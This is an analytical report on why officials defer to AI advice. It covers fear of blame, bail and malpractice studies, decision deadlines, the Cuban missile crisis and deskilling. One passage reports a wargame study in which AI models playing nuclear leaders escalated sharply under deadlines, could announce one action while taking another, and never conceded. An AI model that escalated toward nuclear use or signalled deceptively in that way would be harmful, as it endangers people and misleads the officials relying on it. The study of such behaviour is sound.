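A little arithmetic shows how much difference fear of blame can make. Let s be an official's confidence that he is right when he and the AI disagree about a yes-or-no choice. If he follows the AI, he makes a mistake with probability s, and a mistake of this kind costs him one unit of blame. If he overrides it, he makes a mistake with probability 1 − s, and this costs him k units. An official who wants only to minimise blame overrides if (1 − s)k is less than s, which means:

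s > k/(1 + k)

| Blame for a wrong override, compared with wrongly following (k) | Confidence he needs before he overrides |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 9 | 90% |

When k is 1, he does what he thinks is more likely to be right, so fear of blame doesn't by itself make him defer. He defers because he would be blamed more for wrongly overriding the AI than for wrongly following it. If k is 5 and he is 80 percent sure that the AI is wrong, he expects 1.0 units of blame for overriding it and 0.8 for following it, so he follows it. If his confidence is justified, he will be wrong in 80 out of 100 such cases, rather than the 20 he would get wrong by overriding the AI.

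The value of k also depends on which mistakes people notice. If they notice every wrong override but only half of the mistakes made by following the AI, k doubles.

Most officials also care about the result. Suppose any mistake brings this official four units of regret on top of the blame. A wrong override then brings him nine units and wrongly following the AI brings five, so the ratio falls from 5 to 1.8 and he needs to be only 64 percent sure that the AI is wrong before he overrides it. That is still above 50 percent, so caring about the result reduces his bias toward following the AI but doesn't remove it.

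### Bail judges in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky law let an economist test whether a recommendation affects decisions even when it contains no new information. Soon after an arrest there, a court officer describes the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. The officer also uses a checklist to score the risk that the defendant will be rearrested or fail to appear in court, and can tell the judge whether that risk is low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the new law added a recommendation to require no money from defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

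Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without posting money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. The share barely changed for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had done in about 80 percent of cases before. Allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points among defendants just below the high-risk line. Only about 16 percent of these defendants would otherwise have got lenient bail, so this is an increase of 30 to 40 percent. Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a score that these people were low-risk,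 but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can find out whether a defendant she kept in jail would have committed one. After June 2011, a judge who released a defendant could say she had followed the state's recommendation.

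The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Albright didn't measure blame, and some of it is anecdotal. New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later killed, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. But the Kentucky judges may also have wanted to do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. In another version of the summary, Albright says only that the results fit recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which covers all of these explanations.

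The judges did not defer wholesale. Even after the change, they required money bail in more than half of the cases where the recommendation was against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on jail populations, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns only the first bail decision. The tool was also a checklist backed by law, which gave it an authority that a chatbot lacks.

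Elected judges also seem to follow algorithms more when an election is near. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal shortly after it. These judges are more like politicians than most people studied in this research. But detaining someone is the safe choice for a judge with or without an algorithm, so they may only have been afraid of looking soft. The Kentucky result is harder to explain this way, because the recommendation there was for the choice that exposes a judge to more blame.

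Fear of blame may sometimes improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. Having to be 83 percent sure before overriding the AI could prevent many bad overrides by a badly overconfident official, but if his confidence is accurate, any threshold above 50 percent makes his decisions worse.

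### Doctors in front of mock juries

Experiments with mock jurors measure blame more directly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) asked 2,000 American adults, a nationally representative sample according to HealthExec, to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Each person read one of four versions, in which an AI recommended standard or unusual care and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, jurors were less inclined to hold a doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

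These jurors seem to have cared whether the doctor followed the AI and whether the treatment was standard. If the same pattern holds for politicians, a finance minister would find it hardest to override an AI that recommends what most economists would recommend. Foreign crises often have no standard response, so the result is a weaker guide to how people would react to decisions made in them.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) presented potential jurors with a hypothetical malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*), and varied whether an AI had found it. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient if the AI had missed it too, and notably more did if the AI had found it, according to Medicine@Brown (2025), the magazine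 of Brown University's medical school. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

A follow-up in March 2026 tested whether the order of work matters (Penn State, *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). The radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, 2026, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*). Nearly 75 percent of mock jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's alert, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

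These results give an estimate of k if the share of jurors who blame the radiologist is used to measure the amount of blame. The estimate combines two experiments that may have worded their questions differently, so it shows only the approximate size of the effect.

| What jurors knew | Blamed for a wrong override | Blamed for agreeing with a wrong AI | k | Confidence needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
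| One reading, no error rate | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| One reading, error rate given when both were wrong | 75% | 33% | 2.3 | 69% |
| Two readings, no error rate | 53% | 50% | 1.1 | 51% |

The imbalance is real but far below the 5 or 9 that would make overriding the AI very rare. It nearly disappears if the radiologist looked at the scan independently first. Jurors may have taken the extra reading as a sign of diligence, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion.

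*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that liability probably influences whether doctors follow AI advice. A head of government is in a different position because she answers to voters, who rarely judge one decision by itself. No judge tells them what standard to apply, and many formed their opinion of her long ago.

### From the analyst to the minister

In a government, an AI's recommendation usually passes through several people before a minister sees it. Suppose an AI recommends sanctions against a foreign bank. An analyst thinks this is probably a mistake, because the bank pays for her country's gas imports. Before the office had an AI, she would have written down her own view. Now she has to explain in writing why she disagrees with a recommendation already on file, and if she is wrong, anyone who investigates will find both the recommendation and her objection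 to it.

She says nothing and passes the paper up. The minister's adviser also has doubts, but he sees that the analyst apparently did not object to the recommendation. If he opposes it and is wrong, he will have overruled both the AI and the analyst. If he says nothing either, the minister would have to overrule all three to reject it. The figures below are invented to show how this could work.

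| | Confidence that the AI is wrong | k | Confidence needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 75% | 4 | 80% |
| Adviser | 70% | 6 | 86% |
| Minister | 60% | 9 | 90% |

All three think the sanctions are probably a mistake, and the government imposes them anyway. If each has a separate reason for doubt and would otherwise have thought the AI as likely to be right as wrong, their combined odds against it are 3 × 2.33 × 1.5, or 10.5 to 1. That makes the AI about 91 percent likely to be wrong. Even the minister would override it at those odds, but she never learns that the other two have doubts.

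The analyst also has little to gain by being right. If her objection stops the sanctions, the gas keeps flowing and nobody notices. In research by Moynihan and Nielsen, performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance (The Mandarin, *Politicians happy to blame public servants*). The minister has rivals who would gladly publicise a failed override, because people pay more attention to negative messages than to positive ones, according to Weaver's later work (Brookings, *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*).

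Written advice from human experts has always had some of this effect. But experts take time to write, so many questions reach a minister without a formal recommendation. An AI can produce one for every question, and an official then has to justify departing from each one.

### Who takes the blame when the AI is wrong

The argument so far assumes that following the AI protects people from blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives reasons to doubt this. In a crash, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force to protect the driver. Elish thinks that human operators often protect machines in a similar way, by taking the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong.

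One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a journalist said in a later documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging.

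The operators at Three Mile Island took the blame for overriding a machine, whereas a test driver in Arizona came under suspicion in 2018 for failing to override one. She was at the wheel of a self-driving Uber car when it killed a pedestrian. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

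If people blame the human whether he wrongly follows the AI or wrongly overrides it, following it gives him little protection. An official might expect 5 units of blame for wrongly overriding the AI and 1 for wrongly following it, when wrongly following it would actually bring 4. The ratio k would then be 1.25, and he would need to be only 56 percent sure that the AI was wrong before overriding it. But he may learn this only after the first scandal, and until then he will act on the protection he expects.

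The law can also hold one person responsible even when she controls little of what happens. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the "final authority" over it, even though a computer does much of the flying. A head of government is in a similar position. But unlike the operators at a power plant, she can choose which systems her office uses, and she has a press office, as well as staff she can blame. So the adviser who forwarded the AI's recommendation is more likely to become the crumple zone.

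Elish gives a counterexample in which the machine took the blame. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and newspapers blamed the computer. But the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that people are most likely to blame the operator straight after a highly publicised accident. Following an AI's advice will therefore probably give a leader less protection from blame when a missile strike he approved hits a hospital than when his pension reform slowly fails.

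### When using AI is embarrassing

Using AI can be politically risky for leaders today. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* ridiculed Kristersson for asking chatbots for a second opinion, and a South Korean politician asked why the country didn't replace President Lee with Gemini. If voters would blame a leader twice as much for a mistake she made on a chatbot's advice as for one she made against it, k is 0.5, and she would reject advice she thought was 60 percent likely to be right.

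But people mocked Kristersson and Lee for using AI and saying so, not because a policy had failed. A leader can avoid such mockery by keeping quiet about the AI while still following its advice, so mockery may do more to hide deference than to prevent it. Her staff can all still see what the AI recommended, and an adviser might be afraid to overrule it even while she is afraid to admit that it exists.

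Public opinion could also change. In a Medical Economics (2025) interview, the law professor Sara Gerke says that for now doctors are safest using AI to confirm their own judgement. As AI becomes more accurate and more common, she expects that jurors may come to see following it as the reasonable choice, even when its advice departs from normal practice. Something similar could happen in politics if an inquiry found that a minister had ignored a correct AI warning before a terrorist attack. The opposition would then ask after every later disaster what the AI had recommended. Published accuracy figures could also shift opinion this way, since they made Bernstein's mock jurors more forgiving of a radiologist when the radiologist and the AI were both wrong.

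An experiment could measure k for voters directly. Researchers would describe the same failed policy to every voter, but tell some that the leader had followed an AI and others that she had overruled one. They would need to repeat the experiment every year or two, because k may change a lot between 2026 and 2030.

### Making people answer for accuracy

Although fear of blame may lead officials to defer to an AI, holding people accountable has sometimes reduced automation bias in the laboratory. In an experiment with simulated flights, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. Students whose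 automated aid was right 60 percent of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, a BrainFacts article, describes a hiring study in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs also didn't help, but giving them separate ratings instead of one overall score did.

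In the successful experiments, people were accountable for being right, and following a wrong machine did not excuse them. In the terms used above, k was close to 1. An official who has to explain every override, but never why he agreed, is accountable for departing from the AI's advice rather than for being right. He also has to guess what the people judging him will think. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that trying to anticipate others' preferences can lead to worse decisions.

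A prime minister could tell her staff that she will hold them equally responsible for passing on bad AI advice and for rejecting good AI advice. That would bring k closer to 1 inside her office. But she can't make the same promise for newspapers, courts or the next government, and a cautious official will consider them too.

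## Short decision times in a crisis

Even an official who wants to be right, and who fears no blame for overriding an AI, needs time to check its advice, and in a crisis he may not have enough. The decision window is the time between learning of a problem and the last moment when a decision can still affect the outcome. AI delivers recommendations earlier in that window, but it can also help shorten it.

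### Fast advice and slow checks

An AI shortens the time needed to produce a recommendation much more than the time a person needs to check one. Suppose a foreign ministry takes 30 hours to work out how to respond to a rival's naval exercise, and the president's office takes another 10 hours to check the result. Its staff call the ambassador, ask the navy whether the plan is feasible and look at the intelligence behind it. An AI might cut the 30 hours to one. The 10 hours would shrink much less, because staff spend them mostly on reaching people and thinking about what they hear.

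If the president has 48 hours to decide, the AI clearly helps, because it leaves her 37 hours to spare instead of 8. If she has 90 minutes, she gets a finished recommendation but has only half an hour left for a check that takes ten hours. She has to accept or reject the advice without fully checking it, and if she thinks the AI is usually right, accepting is the sensible choice. A short deadline can therefore make a leader defer to the AI even if she is neither lazy nor afraid of blame.

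Half an hour may be enough for a partial check that confirms the most important fact, such as where the rival's ships are, but she has to know which fact that is. In the ministry's 30 hours, officials also argue about the plan as they draft it, and sometimes find that half of it won't work. An AI that delivers a plan in an hour removes this scrutiny as well as the delay.

### How rivals shorten each other's windows

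Suppose two hostile states, North and South, each need 40 hours to prepare and check a decision before acting. Each then has about 40 hours before the other can act. If North adopts an AI that lets it act after 11 hours, South has only 11 hours, even though South has changed nothing.

| | North can act after | South therefore has | South needs, with a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an AI | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
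| Only North has one | 11 hours | 11 hours | 40 hours |
| Both have one | 11 hours | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| North halves its checking | 6 hours | 6 hours | 11 hours |

The first speed-up mostly removes drafting time. Once both states have an AI, nearly all the remaining time is spent on checking, so a state can only become faster than its rival by checking less. If North cuts its checks, South may cut its own to keep up, which leaves North less time in turn. Both would be safer with 40 hours to decide, but neither wants to be the only one to slow down.

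This race happens only where acting first brings a large advantage, for example because a surprise attack could destroy the other side's aircraft on the ground. A government that answers a tariff a week late loses little, and a state whose forces would survive a first strike can wait. But leaders act on how much time they think they have, so South may cut its checks because it wrongly believes that North has done so.

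Decision times are shortest in nuclear war. An American president is usually estimated to have about six minutes to decide whether to launch after a warning of incoming missiles. Ronald Reagan gave this figure in his memoir *An American Life* (1990), and asked how anyone could apply reason at such a time. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less, but detecting it, briefing the president and sending out the order use up most of that time. The estimate assumes that the president wants to launch before the missiles land, so one who is willing to wait has longer. The problem predates AI, and a law requiring a human to decide would not give the president enough time to check an AI system's recommendation.

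### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is a good test of how much having more time to decide matters, because Kennedy secretly recorded many of the discussions. He learned of the Soviet missile sites at 8:45 on the morning of 16 October 1962 and met his advisers three hours later. The JFK Library publishes part of the meeting's transcript. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, described two courses, a quick air strike or a build-up of pressure that would give the Soviets a chance to back down. They then talked mostly about how much to bomb, and a naval blockade came up only as an addition to bombing. Near the end Kennedy listed a strike on the missiles as his first option and said, "We're certainly going to do number one". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked whether he had definitely ruled out a political approach. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint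 Chiefs of Staff, also noted that the president was certain about destroying the known missiles (Taylor, in *Memorandum for the record*).

At a second meeting that evening, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, described a blockade as a middle course. So if Kennedy had had 24 hours to decide, he would still have heard of the option, but as one adviser's new idea competing with a strike he had already called certain.

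The balance shifted over the next four days. By 20 October the president had written plans for a blockade and for an air strike. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), McNamara argued for the blockade but listed its disadvantages first. It would be slow and cause political trouble at home, and it might make the United States look weak. He then said that an air strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles, kill several thousand Russians and perhaps escalate to general war. Taylor answered that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets hid them, but Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel, disagreed. Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade, while preparing for a possible strike two or three days later.

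A meeting the next day shows how easily a leader in a hurry could have misunderstood the odds. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), officials assumed there were about 48 missiles in Cuba and had found about 30 of them. Taylor said the best he could offer was to destroy 90 percent of the known missiles, or about 27, which would leave about 21 on the island. But in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, the CIA director, McCone (1962), recorded the figure as a 90 percent probability, apparently of destroying all the missiles. A president who saw only McCone's version would have thought the strike far safer than it was.

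In *Thirteen Days* (1969), his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Attorney General Robert Kennedy wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The political scientist Graham Allison goes further in *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (Christian Science Monitor, 2012). He reports that Robert Kennedy had no doubt that his brother, the president, would have bombed the missile sites and then invaded if forced to choose within 48 hours.

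The recording of the first morning supports Robert Kennedy on this point, although he was not a neutral witness. History News Network quotes him mocking the idea of a blockade on 18 October, and *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to his own memoir.

A 24-hour window would have left no time for people to write the case against the strike, fly most of the reconnaissance missions or change their minds. AI could have made up for some of this by interpreting the photographs within minutes and drafting both plans on the first morning, which supports DiNapoli's argument that it would have helped Kennedy. But AI could not have replaced the reconnaissance aircraft, which bad weather had helped to keep away in September. If it had recommended the air strike, nobody would have had time to build a case against that advice.

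Kennedy did not know the most dangerous fact, which was that Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons. Allison thinks their commander would almost certainly have used them against an invasion. Nuclear warheads had been arriving since 4 October, according to the New York Review of Books, but neither the extra days of discussion nor an AI reading the same files would necessarily have uncovered the weapons. The longer discussion still protected Kennedy, because it led him to a first step that he could reverse.

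The government also had more time than it first seemed. On the first morning, McNamara insisted that any strike had to come before the missiles became operational. By 20 October sixteen of them were operational, and the government was still deliberating. An AI asked on 16 October for the best plan within McNamara's deadline might have produced a good one, but the government did not need to meet that deadline.

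### Other crises

One crisis isn't enough to show that more time generally helps. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined how American presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. The researchers looked for seven symptoms of poor decision-making, such as considering too few alternatives, and asked outside experts to rate the outcomes. Crises in which decision-making showed many of these symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict.

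*Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) objects that their sources were incomplete. It uses the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, to argue that newer evidence casts doubt on both their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. A historian's paper, *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, also disputes Janis's high opinion of the ExComm and argues that faulty premises guided the group throughout. More time for debate may do little to correct an assumption that all the participants share.

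The strongest evidence against blaming poor decisions on short decision times comes from Schafer and Crichlow (2002). *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* examined 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, with 21 experts rating the outcomes. Stress and time limits mattered very little, either for the outcomes or for how well the groups handled information. The groups' structure and handling of information mattered much more. An earlier study of 19 crises, *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), also linked errors to a lack of impartial leadership and methodical procedures.

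These results suggest that a well-run group can cope with a deadline of days. They are weaker evidence about deadlines of minutes, which were probably rare among the cases. The groups also gathered and argued over information themselves. An AI that delivers a finished recommendation changes how a group handles information, which was the part of the process that mattered most.

### Experiments with a timer

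*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. In the second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Half the participants worked against a timer that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle.

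| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Average score with AI advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Followed wrong or second-best advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Followed wrong or second-best advice shown after their own answer | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice before answering, the timer made them much more likely to follow poor advice. They had some reason to rely on the AI more, though, because the timer hurt people without an AI far more than people with one, and the AI's benefit grew from 11 points to 23. Among people who had to answer before seeing the advice, the increase in following poor advice was smaller and could be due to chance. They also took longer, at 55 seconds per puzzle compared with 41.

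An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, found no significant increase in reliance on poor advice. Each participant worked both with and without the timer, and people kept working fast after it was removed. If officials behave the same way, an office that stops checking the AI's advice during a crisis may not resume checking when the crisis ends.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) found a similar trade-off when people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment on pathology, found that average reliance on the AI rose only from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its advice) to 1 (adopting it completely).

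Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they kept the answer they already had. If this holds for leaders, a president who is short of time may keep her own view if she formed it before the AI's advice arrived, but will probably follow the advice if she started from it.

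The participants in these experiments were not deciding on war, and most of the puzzles took about a minute. The results support the claim that people check less when they have less time, but they don't show how much less a president would check in an eight-hour window.

### Deadlines and the AI's own advice

A deadline may affect both an AI's advice and the person receiving it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could announce one action and take another. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline.

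OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne scored each action on a scale where 125 is nuclear threats and alerts, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude Sonnet 4's median was about 850 in both conditions, but its win rate fell from 100 percent without a deadline to 33 percent with one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one. It had chosen an action scored at 950 in one game and 725 in the other.

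Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think. A player who is losing on the last turn has little to lose by gambling, so GPT-5.2 may simply have responded to the rules of the game. The models played leaders rather than advising them, and companies have since released more capable models.

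The result still matters for how governments test an advisor, because an AI that recommends restraint in an unhurried trial might recommend something else on the night before an ultimatum expires, when officials have the least time to notice the change. The models also never used any of their eight options for conceding something, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Kennedy's settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, included a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

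### The *Vincennes* and Stanislav Petrov

People under extreme time pressure sometimes overrule automated systems. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later the crew shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this case as algorithm aversion, because the crew overruled the ship's combat system.

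The American military's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system's data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards the ship. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how they read the data. If so, they misread the system's output rather than weighing it and rejecting it. A leader who is sure that an enemy is about to attack could misread a correct AI briefing in the same way.

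On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre when its satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Petrov told *The Washington Post* (1999) that he had relied partly on a feeling. He had also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

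Petrov could not inspect the satellites in the few minutes he had, but he could quickly compare the alarm with what he already knew about how an attack would probably look. A leader with little time can also use what she learned before the crisis, even when she can't check the AI's reasoning. But prior expectations don't guarantee a good decision, since they helped Petrov and misled the crew of the *Vincennes*.

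These two cases show that time pressure doesn't always produce deference, but they don't show how often people resist. They are famous because of what happened when people went against the machine, while few people hear about an operator who accepts a correct alert. Both systems also gave factual reports rather than policy recommendations.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is evidence of how much AI can speed up military operations. American forces used Maven, a system that combines data from many sources to find and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. When an American army corps used Maven earlier, twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

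*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If twenty people had shared the checking equally and worked without a break, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. The real figure could be much higher or lower. More people may have worked on the strikes, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war.

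One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026. If outdated intelligence was the cause, people with more time might have caught the error, but only if they had used that time to check newer images.

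This evidence concerns the speed of operations. Maven helped officers find and strike targets, but nobody has shown that it influenced the decision to go to war. Fast operations could still leave a leader less time to reconsider. A president who wants to pause after the first day may find that her forces have already hit a thousand targets and that the enemy is retaliating.

### When faster analysis leaves more time

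Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to deliberate. If an AI delivers in one hour an analysis that used to take a ministry 30, the leader can spend the other 29 hours questioning it. This works when the deadline doesn't depend on how quickly the two sides make decisions. In the Cuban missile crisis, the deadline depended largely on how fast Soviet crews could finish the missile sites and how long the White House could keep its discovery secret, which McNamara put at about a week. Faster American analysis would not have shortened either. Robert Kennedy thought that most great crises allow time for debate, so leaders may gain time this way more often than the six-minute estimate suggests. They gain none when each side fears that the other will strike first, because each then uses the time it saves to act sooner.

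The leader also has to use the time she gains to check the AI's advice, although her staff may want to use it for the next decision. If an AI had recommended an air strike by noon on 16 October 1962, Kennedy would have had to hold off on a finished plan for four days while his advisers argued and General Taylor told him that this was the last chance to act.

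## How leaders, staff and institutions lose the skill

Kennedy's advisers could use four extra days well because many of them had spent years drafting plans and arguing about them. The same four days would be much less useful to people who had left that work to an AI. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, or the failure to acquire it. It can happen to a leader and her advisers, and also to a whole ministry if the people who have a skill retire before anyone below them has learned it.

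Nobody has measured this loss of skill in a head of government's office. Researchers have studied it in pilots, doctors and programmers, whose mistakes are much easier to count.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants that computers control most of the time. Engineers often automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, yet they still expect the operators to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge showed that this makes the operators' skill both more important and harder to keep.

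The same could happen in a foreign ministry. Suppose a desk officer drafts options, an adviser compares them and the president chooses one.

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. The desk officer might have used to draft 100 sets of options a year, perhaps ten of them hard. Once an AI drafts the 90 easy ones, such as replies to routine protests, she is left with the ten that are hard because the facts are secret or the ministers can't agree on what they want. The adviser now compares options only when the AI can't rank them. The president notices the least change, because most of the problems that reached her were already hard.

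The easy cases were also practice for the hard ones. The desk officer's predecessor drafted 300 sets of options in three years, while she drafts 30 in the same time. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. An experienced operator who only watches the controls for years may therefore lose his skill. Yet he has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

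Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A president who leaves a trade dispute to an AI for months, and steps in on the night it turns into a blockade, has no such feel for the dispute. She can read a summary in ten minutes, but she has never heard her counterpart make a threat and then drop it.

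People must also monitor work they no longer do. An engineer installs a computer because it controls the plant better than the operator can, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since the operator can't redo the computer's calculations and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The adviser in the ministry is in the same position when the AI compares forty past cases of sanctions. He would notice if it got a minister's name wrong, but probably not if it misjudged why six of the cases failed. Some plants made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Advisers could likewise end up initialling every page of an AI briefing without taking in what it says.

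Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. An AI could similarly hide the decline of an alliance by drafting a soothing reply to each of the ally's complaints. The president would then discover how bad relations were only when the ally recalled its ambassador.

The less people use a skill at work, the more training they need to replace the lost practice. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might therefore require the most spending on training, because they rarely need human help. A finance ministry whose AI handled sanctions well would probably do the opposite and stop paying officials to learn about them, much as a leader with a good advisor sees less reason to investigate for herself. Trainers also can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted them to teach general problem-solving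 strategies rather than set responses.

Failure is harder to spot in a ministry than in a chemical plant. A plant has a correct temperature and an alarm that sounds when the temperature is wrong, while officials may disagree for years about whether a policy has failed. But officials often have days to read up on a subject, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds to take over. People also resist losing their skills. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, the operators kept in practice by switching to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present. Some ambitious officials will probably keep drafting their own options for similar reasons.

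### Pilots who lost track of the flight

Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer than almost any other profession. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with and without its automated systems. Only two said they ever practised with all the flying aids off, and none still practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

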